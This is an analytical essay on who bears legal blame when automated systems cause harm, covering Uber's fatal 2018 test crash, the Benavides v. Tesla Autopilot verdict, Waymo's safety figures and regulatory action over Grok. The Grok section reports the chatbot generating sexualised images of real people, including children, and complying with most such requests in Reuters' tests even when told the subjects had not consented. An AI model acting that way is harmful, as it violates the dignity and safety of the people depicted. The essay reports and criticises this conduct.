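Morrison's case is harder. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (Morrison, 2026), he welcomed the finding as clearing him of the allegation that he had misled the cabinet. The anti-corruption commission accepted that he had relied on his department's signed assurances about the proposal, one of 51 he brought to the committee that year. This is a good answer to a charge of dishonesty but a weaker one to a charge of carelessness, because a minister who has read in February that a scheme needs a new law can reasonably be expected to ask in March why it no longer does. The commission thought that officials would have reassured him. They may well have done so, but they would have had to put in writing a claim that their own lawyer had contradicted three months earlier.

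The Dutch record supports a narrower conclusion. In her March 2017 memo, Palmen clearly advised her superiors that the office had wronged a particular group of parents, so ignorance doesn't excuse their failure to compensate those families. The memo doesn't show that the officials who had demanded the money years earlier knew they were acting unlawfully, and the Council of State's rulings gave them reason to think their actions were lawful. The judges who upheld those demands also contributed to the harm, and the Council of State later acknowledged that it had kept to its strict reading of the law for too long.

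## Car crashes: Uber's test driver, Tesla's Autopilot and Waymo

Prosecutors charged no official over Robodebt or the Dutch childcare scandal. In Arizona, prosecutors did charge the employee in the driver's seat of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. They did not charge Uber, which had written the software and switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking. A civil jury can divide blame between a company and a driver, as one in Miami did in 2025 between Tesla and a man who had been using its Autopilot system. Waymo's taxis have nobody in the driver's seat, so anyone judging their safety has to look at the company's record.

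### What Uber's software detected

On the evening of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a lit road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. A Volvo SUV that Uber had converted for testing approached at about 44 mph with Uber's software driving. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the software failed. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her.

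The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software did. This timeline comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
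| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, collision imminent |

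The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the software failed to predict where she was going, mainly because it discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's classification. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it lost the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk.

By the time the software recognised the emergency, avoiding her would have required harder braking than Uber allowed. The software then held back the brakes for one second without alerting Vasquez. Uber had added this delay to prevent false alarms from making the car stop violently. After that second, the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, because Uber hadn't designed it to brake hard merely to soften a crash. Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

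Uber could easily have foreseen a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. Its test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber had trained operators for this hazard with motorised dummy pedestrians, but its software could not properly represent a pedestrian outside a crosswalk.

### The safeguards Uber removed

The Volvo came with an automatic emergency braking system that could recognise pedestrians. Uber disabled it during autonomous driving because Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, and because the brakes could not rank conflicting commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so these results may overstate the system's performance, but a British research centre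 that re-created the crash on a closed track also found that the standard car avoided the dummy or slowed substantially.

By December 2018, Uber had moved its radars to another frequency and was leaving Volvo's braking switched on. Uber solved the problem within nine months of a death, so it's hard to argue that solving it beforehand would have been an unreasonable burden.

Until autumn 2017, each Uber test car carried two operators, one to watch the road and one to take notes on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, who took notes on a tablet. This let the company run more cars. Uber had cameras pointing at the operators but rarely reviewed the footage. When it did, between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, so it knew that some of them were not watching the road. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's footage.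 On the night of the crash, she was looking down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads.

People pay less attention when they supervise a machine that rarely fails, which psychologists call automation complacency. The less often the machine fails, the worse they are at noticing when it does. Uber relied on a test driver to catch its software's mistakes, even though it could expect the driver to get worse at this as the software improved.

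The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency, "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". The test division had no safety department and no formal safety plan. Other contributing factors were Arizona's lax supervision of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgement. The findings about Uber come close to describing systemic negligence, but the agency doesn't assign legal blame, and federal law bars plaintiffs from using its accident reports as evidence in suits for damages.

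### Who answered for Herzberg's death

The local prosecutor's office, in Maricopa County, had previously worked with Uber, so it asked the Yavapai County Attorney to decide whether to bring charges, and she found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part (Polk, 2019). Her office did not explain why, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme (Meyer, 2019).

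Maricopa County then charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that Uber had made such a crash inevitable by leaving her without a second employee.

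*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names cases like this after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a system's failure, which protects the technology's reputation. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers that has presented Elish's work, adds that this can happen accidentally or intentionally.

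The Uber case is a difficult test of the idea because Vasquez had real control over the car. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its log recorded no such activity, and her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers later said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone, which would still mean she wasn't watching the road.

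Her conviction is therefore defensible. But Herzberg would probably have survived if Uber had left Volvo's braking on, and perhaps if it had kept the second operator. The death depended on several decisions, and prosecutors pursued only the last, which was made by an employee with no say over the brakes or the staffing. Elish's concept describes that outcome well, though it would be a poor excuse for Vasquez. Uber lost money and months of testing, but nobody who had approved the braking and staffing decisions had to justify them in a criminal court. Because Polk gave no reasons, outsiders can't tell whether the law didn't allow charges against the company or she thought the evidence too weak.

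### Benavides v. Tesla

Vasquez was a trained employee, but most people who supervise a partly automated car are ordinary owners. They can face prosecution too. NHPR reports that California charged a Tesla driver with vehicular manslaughter in 2022, after a car on Autopilot ran a red light and killed two people. It was believed to be the first felony case of its kind. Victims can also sue the manufacturer in civil court.

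On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a 2019 Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. The system steers and controls speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign at more than 60 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*).

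Angulo and Benavides Leon's family claimed that the car was defective because it lacked three features, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) lists while arguing for Tesla's side:

- Geofencing, which would have prevented McGee from using Autopilot on that road
- A camera to check whether he was paying attention
- Automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane

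They also claimed that Tesla's warnings were inadequate and, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do.

The defence argued that McGee caused the crash. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce contends that no car on sale in 2019 would have saved him from his own recklessness. It adds that the three features weren't customary at the time, that cars designed to brake for objects beside the road can stop dangerously for hazards that don't exist, and that nobody needs a warning against looking for a phone on the floor while driving at speed.

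The argument from custom is weak for the first two features, because General Motors had been selling a car with both since 2017. That same year, after a fatal Autopilot crash in Williston, Florida, the NTSB urged six carmakers, including Tesla, to find better ways to detect inattentive drivers and to limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla had been warned of the danger and had an example of how to reduce it two years before McGee's crash. The argument about phantom braking is a better answer on the third feature.

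The accelerator is more of a problem for the plaintiffs, because it bears on causation. If Autopilot had refused to operate on that road, McGee might still have dropped his phone and reached for it. The plaintiffs answered that he looked away because he trusted the car to stop. The jury was entitled to believe that, though a different jury might not have.

The car had recorded useful evidence. According to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc.*, Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked SUV and one of the pedestrians. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla, reports that the company told the plaintiffs certain crash data did not exist, and that an independent researcher later recovered it. In October 2025, the judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. Few injured people can afford an expert to extract data from a wrecked car's computer, so if the manufacturer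 doesn't hand it over, most have to rely largely on the driver's memory.

### How a third of the blame became $243 million

In August 2025, the jury put the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million and found Tesla 33% at fault and McGee 67%. Under comparative fault, the court uses these percentages to divide the compensatory damages, which make up for the victims' losses. The jury sets any punitive damages separately for each defendant.

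- McGee's share: 67% × $129 million = $86.43 million
- Tesla's share: 33% × $129 million = $42.57 million
- Punitive damages against Tesla: $200 million
- Tesla's total: $42.57 million + $200 million = $242.57 million

Florida generally makes each party responsible only for its own share of the damages. If McGee can't pay, the plaintiffs can't collect his $86.43 million from Tesla. Some other states have joint and several liability, under which the plaintiffs could collect the whole $129 million from Tesla, and Tesla could then try to recover McGee's share from him. If the victims had been partly at fault, their award would have shrunk. For example, a pedestrian whom a jury found 10% responsible for a $1 million injury would receive at most $900,000.

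### The dispute over punishment

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the judgment on February 20, 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court (Electrek). On July 9, business groups and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed briefs supporting Tesla. Tesla maintains that the car had no design defect and that Florida law doesn't make the company liable for a driver's error, according to CBT News. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, accepts that responsibility was shared but calls the way Tesla deployed Autopilot reckless.

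Punitive damages make up more than four-fifths of what Tesla owes. Florida caps them at three times the compensatory damages, but the two sides disagree about which compensatory figure to use. Bloom used the full $129 million, which put the cap at $387 million, well above the award. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce would use only Tesla's share, which would lower the cap to $127.71 million. It also argues that the Constitution may limit punitive damages to the amount of compensatory damages.

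| Result of the appeal | Punitive damages | Tesla pays |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment stands | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Cap of three times Tesla's share | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Punishment equal to Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| No punitive damages | None | $42.57 million |
| Tesla not liable | None | Nothing |

For the lower cap, the Chamber relies on a 2023 tobacco case in which the Florida Supreme Court compared the punitive damages with the compensation left after a 50% reduction for the smoker's own fault. That is a reasonable reading, but a court could treat the Tesla case differently because Benavides Leon and Angulo did nothing wrong.

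Tesla may have a better chance of removing the punitive damages altogether. Florida allows them only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. In 2025 a state appeals court refused to allow punitive damages in *Tesla v. Banner*, another Autopilot case, because the system was state of the art, complied with industry and regulatory standards, and came with repeated warnings. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury found McGee primarily responsible. That point is less persuasive, because punitive damages depend on how badly Tesla behaved, and a company can behave very badly while causing less than half of the harm.

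Most such disputes never set a legal precedent. Tesla settled another suit over an Autopilot death in September 2026, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026). A settlement can compensate a family quickly, but it leaves no finding of fault that later families could use in their own suits.

### Crash reports, recalls and permits

Arizona did not ask Uber for a safety plan before the company tested its cars there, and the federal safety self-assessment was voluntary. The NTSB recommended making both compulsory. Waymo, a sister company of Google, now carries passengers under closer supervision, much of which takes place after the cars are on the road.

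Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, has required companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or advanced driver assistance. The reports have made it much harder to hide a serious crash, but they don't include the miles driven, so a company with a large, safe fleet can report more crashes than one with a small, dangerous fleet. Legislators have proposed similar incident reports for the most advanced AI models.

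Federal law also requires a manufacturer that finds a safety defect to notify NHTSA and repair it for free. For automated cars, the repair is often a software update. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other because both misjudged its movement as it was towed at an odd angle. Unlike most human drivers' mistakes, a software error can affect every car in a fleet, and the update that followed corrected the whole fleet. In the same month, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers' attention. Recalls don't always bring an immediate repair. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, November 2026) reported that one of the two defects had no fix yet.

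A regulator that issues permits can act faster, and before anyone gets hurt. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several of them entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries and then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Its cars kept running on city streets. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing only after Herzberg's death.

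### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

The same Fortune article reports that over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo did the analysis itself. Its researchers explained how they build the human baseline in an earlier study of 56.7 million miles (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). In outline:

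1. Count Waymo's crashes with any reported injury, whoever was at fault, and divide by its driverless miles.
2. Count injury crashes of human-driven cars in police records for the same areas and similar roads, and divide by the estimated miles people drove there.
3. Raise the human rate to allow for crashes that nobody reported to the police, which NHTSA puts at about 32% of injury crashes.
4. Adjust the human rate for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

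The third step helps Waymo because it raises the human figure. If the adjusted human figure is 100 injury crashes, Waymo's is 18. Without the adjustment, the human figure would be 68, and Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes. So if the 2026 analysis used the same correction, its conclusion would hold without it.

The human average also includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars. A sober person in a new car with automatic braking would be a tougher comparison, and probably a fairer one for a passenger who could otherwise take a well-run taxi. The figures are also much less informative about deaths. American drivers have a little over one fatality per 100 million miles, so we would expect only about three in 270 million miles.

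Even so, an 82% reduction is too large for these choices to explain away. But it doesn't establish whether every part of the service is safe. The cars that drove into the freeway closure injured nobody, so they would not have affected the figure.

### Whether liability delays safer cars

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to the Tesla verdict on the grounds that, if automated cars prevent injuries, lawsuits that keep them off the road can cause injuries. It points out that the plaintiffs never claimed that all cars need geofencing or driver cameras, only that this car needed them because it had Autopilot. Tesla could therefore have reduced its risk of liability by leaving Autopilot out. The Chamber fears that manufacturers will respond by withholding technology that would save lives. It also warns that jurors judge old designs with hindsight.

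Delaying the deployment of automated vehicles could lead to many more injury crashes. If human drivers would have 100 injury crashes a year on certain journeys and an automated fleet would have 18, each year of delay would mean 82 additional injury crashes.

But suppose a cheap software change would prevent five of the fleet's 18 crashes. A company that leaves it out still runs a much safer service than human drivers would, but it has let five crashes happen to save a little money. The Hand formula compares the cost of the change with the harm in those five crashes, and excludes the 82 crashes the fleet already prevents. Likewise, a surgeon who leaves a sponge inside a patient can't defend herself by citing the lives she has saved. The company can avoid this liability by making the change, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little reason to delay the fleet.

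The objection is stronger when juries make mistakes or damages are hard to predict, because a careful company might then hold back a useful product if it can't be sure its care will protect it from liability. This risk is a reason to set clear limits on punitive damages, but a much weaker reason to excuse a company from compensating people it carelessly injured.

It is also far from clear that Autopilot belongs in the same category as Waymo. A 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, whereas there is evidence that automatic emergency braking does. Partial automation needs an attentive driver, but it works well enough most of the time that drivers can more easily stop paying attention. It can therefore be reasonable to require a camera that monitors the driver in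 cars with Autopilot but not in cars without it.

The Chamber would leave such design choices to engineers and safety regulators, but in 2019 regulators had set few requirements. In November of that year, the NTSB found that NHTSA had no mandatory standards for automated driving or even for automatic emergency braking. Tesla's compliance with the existing rules was therefore weak evidence that it had been careful.

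In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) prefers to let courts apply general tort law to new technologies, because legislators can't predict how a technology will develop and large companies tend to shape the rules written for it. He is mainly arguing against new regulation, but his reasoning also counts against special protection for manufacturers. Florida's legislature considered such protection in 2026. Electrek reports that Senate Bill 1616 would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages against them only in narrow circumstances. The bill died in committee on March 13, but its sponsor can introduce it again next session.

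## Sexual images made with Grok: misuse by users and design by the company

In the Tesla case, a jury divided the blame between a careless driver and the company that designed his car. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, raises the same question of how to divide blame, but many of the people who misused it were worse than careless because they picked a victim on purpose. xAI was the developer, and Musk's social network, X, was the deployer because it had built Grok into its service.

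### The images and the restrictions

From late December 2025, large numbers of X users asked Grok to undress people in photographs. A user could reply to a stranger's picture with a short request, such as to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered picture in the same thread, where she and everyone else could see it. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that users also had Grok undress children and put them in sexualised positions.

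She puts the number of child abuse images at 23,000 or more. The figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made on X in the 11 days from December 29. The group estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million images were sexualised, or 190 a minute, and that about 23,000 appeared to sexualise children.

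Each image in the sample stands for 230 images, so the group must have found only about 100 sexualised images of children. With so few, chance alone could put the true number anywhere between about 18,000 and 28,000, so "at least 23,000" is too confident. "Sexualised" is also a broader category than child sexual abuse material as criminal law defines it. Because the group didn't study the users' requests, it couldn't tell how many images were made from photographs of real people who had not consented. *The New York Times* made a more cautious but still enormous estimate, that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days were sexualised images of women.

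X first responded at the start of January, when its Safety account warned users that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content "will suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploads it (Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026)). On January 9, X limited image generation in replies to paying subscribers, and the British government objected that this turned an unlawful service into a premium one. On January 14, xAI restricted image editing for all Grok users, according to Reuters' *California AG sends cease and desist letter to xAI on deepfake images*.

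The restrictions worked poorly at first. After the company announced them, Reuters reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised versions. Grok complied in 45 of 55 attempts in the first round, even when the reporters told it that the subjects had not consented. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) also describes this finding.

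### The case against the users

There are good arguments for X's position that the users are to blame. Each user chose a photograph, typed the request and could have guessed that the person pictured would object. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a US federal crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI-generated ones. The requests on X were public posts from particular accounts, so the police had better evidence than they usually get from a private app. Punishing the users also leaves image editing available to everyone who uses it lawfully.

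But no police force could investigate misuse on this scale. Spending one hour on each of 3 million images would take about 1,700 officers a year. Many of the users were anonymous or lived in other countries. Prosecutors could pursue only some cases, and users who know this have little to fear. Convicting one user also doesn't stop another from making the same request.

### The case against the company

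A group of American attorneys general blamed Grok's design. According to the D.C. Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood*, xAI purposely gave Grok the ability to make explicit material and then put it into X, where millions of people could easily transform photographs that others had posted. CyberScoop's *California AG launches investigation into X’s sexualized deepfakes* reports that xAI had also promoted a "spicy mode" for explicit content as a feature that set Grok apart from its rivals.

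The evidence of carelessness is fairly strong. Internal documents reported by *The Washington Post* suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Vergnolle contrasts this with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of the year. When Reuters gave the same or similar requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, all three refused. Grok's departure from this common industry practice was easy for a reporter to test, and it counts against xAI.

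xAI could have prevented much of the harm without a perfect filter by keeping edited photographs of real people out of public replies. It would have given up a popular feature but needed no technical advance. The company could answer that no filter is perfect and that a strict one blocks harmless requests, such as a swimwear shop's edits of its own catalogue. The weak results of the restrictions it added in January support the first point. Those restrictions could also count against xAI in a lawsuit. American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later repair to prove negligence, but they may admit it to show that the repair was feasible if the company denies that.

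French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a March 2026 *Le Monde* article that Vergnolle links to. If they could prove that, the company would look much more like a bad actor than a negligent one.

### When a user's crime breaks the chain of causation

Users and the company can both be to blame, just as a burglar and the caretaker who left the door open can both be at fault. But a company sued for negligence can argue that the user's crime was an intervening act, one that came between the company's carelessness and the harm. If a court finds that the act was also a superseding cause, which breaks the chain of causation, the company owes nothing, however careless it was.

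Older cases gave a lot of weight to malice. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad Co.* (1910), gasoline leaked from a derailed tank car, a man struck a match and the explosion injured a bystander. Kentucky's highest court held that the railroad could be liable if the man had struck the match carelessly, but not if he had meant to start a fire, because the railroad had no reason to expect such a crime.

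Modern courts ask mainly whether the defendant should have foreseen that kind of wrongdoing. Under the Restatement, a third person's act, even a crime, does not break the chain of causation if the risk of that act is part of what made the defendant's conduct careless. Leaving the door open is careless because burglars might come in, so the caretaker can't use the burglary as a defence.

A company that invites the misconduct is in an even weaker position. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to reach a disc jockey driving around the city. Two teenagers raced after him and killed another driver by forcing him off the road. The station argued that the teenagers were responsible for their own driving. California's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because it had foreseeably encouraged the race.

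On this approach, an ordinary request to Grok probably wouldn't break the chain. Apps that undress people in photographs had existed for years. The Markup's *California investigates Elon Musk’s AI company after avalanche of complaints* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 15% of high school students had heard of or seen sexually explicit imagery of someone they knew at school. The argument also gets stronger with each day of the scandal. On December 29, the company could perhaps claim it had underestimated its users, but by January, when X was threatening them with consequences, the company knew what they were doing.

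Other misuse could break the chain of causation between xAI's design and the harm. If a user spent days writing a prompt to defeat a good filter, a court could reasonably decide that xAI had done enough, or that nobody could have expected the attack. If the user took a harmless picture from Grok and made it explicit with another company's software, xAI's design would have contributed very little to the harm.

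The plaintiff would also have to prove that better safeguards would have prevented her injury. xAI could argue that the user would have used another app instead. That may be true of someone already using such apps, but it's much less plausible for someone who typed a request because he had seen others do it. Another app also wouldn't have posted the picture under her photograph. Even if she proved this, the claim could fail because her injury is mainly emotional.

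Plaintiffs are already suing xAI. Vergnolle cites one complaint alleging that the company left out "industry-standard guardrails" and an accusation, reported in September 2026, that it trained its model on child sexual abuse material. These are only allegations so far. American law gives online platforms immunity for their users' posts, but this may protect xAI less than it protects most websites because Grok made the images itself.

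### The regulators

Regulators don't have to prove that a particular image injured a particular woman. Four of them opened cases within about six weeks.

| Authority | Law | Opened in 2026 | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | Online Safety Act | January 12 | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |
| European Commission, the EU's executive | Digital Services Act | January 26 | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
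| UK Information Commissioner's Office | UK data protection law | February 3 | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
| Ireland's Data Protection Commission | EU data protection law | February 17 | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |

Ofcom promised to treat its investigation of X "as a matter of the highest priority", according to Advanced Television's *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*. It is examining whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal content, took proportionate steps to prevent users from seeing it and removed it quickly. On February 3, Ofcom determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it has certain functions, such as letting users interact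 or search. Ofcom could therefore pursue X, which deployed Grok, but not its developer, xAI. New York's audit law similarly covers employers but not the vendors of their software.

Ofcom planned for its researchers to test X and Grok in February and March, using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. On October 14 it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and complaints. It set aside the duties to protect children from harmful content, without making any finding, after X closed a gap that had let some unverified accounts see pornography. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), this gap wasn't directly related to the reports about Grok.

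Nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice of contravention, which must come before X's reply and any final decision. It expected to publish another update by the end of the year. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block a site, or to make advertisers and payment companies withdraw from it.

The European Commission could find X in breach of the Digital Services Act without deciding how much of the blame belongs to users. The Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create for society, and X had to do the assessment whether or not anyone misused Grok. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the investigation will cover whether X met these requirements for Grok, and whether it sent the Commission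 a special risk report before deploying features that could have a critical impact.

Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok as a risk. In one, X described child abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread a "low risk item". She argues that X had to include Grok because it was either part of X's service or a related system. The omission shows a serious weakness in self-assessment, worse than the generous scoring in Canada's questionnaire, because a platform that can choose which of its products to assess can leave out the most dangerous.

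On December 3, 2026, Vergnolle was still waiting for the European Commission's decision. The same day, the Commission published preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements, more than two and a half years after proceedings began in April 2024, according to its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). At that pace, preliminary findings on Grok would come in the second half of 2028.

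Regulators have already fined X €120 million under the act for breaches unrelated to these images, including the blue checkmarks on X accounts, which they considered deceptive. X is asking an EU court to annul the fine, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). The Commission can expect similar resistance if it issues a fine over Grok.

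Data protection law gives regulators another way to act against the developer. A photograph of a recognisable person is personal data, so a company needs a lawful basis to process it, whether the company runs a social network or only a chatbot. The British investigation covers X and xAI. The Irish regulator supervises X for the whole EU because X's European business is based in Dublin.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation on January 14 and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days later. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) cites the criminal law on child abuse material and the state's civil laws. He also demanded that xAI stop facilitating such images, according to Engadget's *California AG sends cease and desist to xAI over Grok's explicit deepfakes*, so his case doesn't depend on treating the company as the user who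 requested them. In February he told Reuters that xAI had deflected responsibility and still let paying subscribers make some sexualised content. The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reports that his office was still in discussions with the company and wanted confirmation that the conduct had stopped.

Indonesia and Malaysia acted much faster, blocking Grok on January 10 and 11, and the Philippines followed within days. All three had restored access by early February after the company promised safeguards. A block stops the harm at once and gives the company a strong reason to negotiate, but it cuts off lawful users. It also doesn't require anyone to establish who was careless or to compensate the victims.

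### What the EU banned

The scandal also led to a new ban in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed amendments to simplify the act. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* (2026) reports that negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states added a ban on AI practices that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban became law in July 2026, with other changes that mostly delay or simplify the act, and took effect on December 2. The EU wrote the ban in less than a year, while its case against X under existing law remained undecided.

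The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two prohibited practices to Article 5 of the act. The first covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". The second covers child sexual abuse material, with an exception for work such as police investigations and safety testing.

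The ban applies to deployers and to providers, the act's term for companies that develop a system or put it on the market under their own name. A deployer breaks it only by deliberately using a system to make the prohibited material. Accidental generation doesn't count, and neither does lawful use of a system that lacks safeguards. The AI Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so the ban doesn't cover most of the users whom X blamed and leaves them to national criminal law. For companies, the act's maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

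### Whether the ban reaches careless design

A ban on "nudification apps" might seem to cover only products built for the purpose, but this one goes further. A provider breaks it in either of two situations. In the first, making such material is the system's intended purpose. In the second, three things are true:

- The system's design makes such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
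- Users can get it without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

The second situation is very close to negligence. Liability isn't strict, because a company that takes adequate precautions complies even if some prohibited images get through. But the authorities don't have to prove that anyone suffered an injury. A company also can't avoid liability by blaming its users, because the test already covers foreseeable misuse.

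If the ban had applied in January 2026, the first two conditions would have been easy to establish, because people had misused similar software for years and Grok needed only a typed request. The third would probably have been met too. Under the regulation's preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, but Grok accepted requests that its rivals were refusing. This standard should also rise as the best safeguards improve, so a company can't rely for long on safeguards that were adequate at launch.

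However, the ban would have missed many of the images. The preamble limits "intimate parts" to the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, and it expressly excludes partly nude pictures that don't reveal them. A woman whom Grok put in an opaque bikini would usually have no protection unless the picture also showed sexually explicit activity. Legislators had a reason to draw the line there, since a ban on revealing clothing would also cover ordinary fashion pictures. But being shown in a bikini rather than nude does little to lessen the humiliation of a woman whose photograph a stranger has altered.

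The word "reliably" will also cause arguments, because the regulation doesn't set an acceptable number of failures. If users make a million prohibited requests a month and a filter stops 99.9% of them, a thousand images still get through. Developers that publish their models' weights have even more leeway, because under the preamble, what corrections are reasonable depends partly on how a model is released.

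The amendments give the Commission's AI Office power over AI systems embedded in very large platforms, but enforcement against X could be difficult. The preamble makes the platform's own risk assessment under the Digital Services Act the "first point of entry", and X left Grok out of that assessment three times. The AI Office may therefore have to use its power to open its own investigation.

Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new ban or only vigorous enforcement of its existing rules. If her reading of the Digital Services Act is right, enforcement would have been enough for Grok on X. But the act's risk duties apply to very large platforms and search engines, whereas the ban also covers stand-alone chatbots and small companies' apps.

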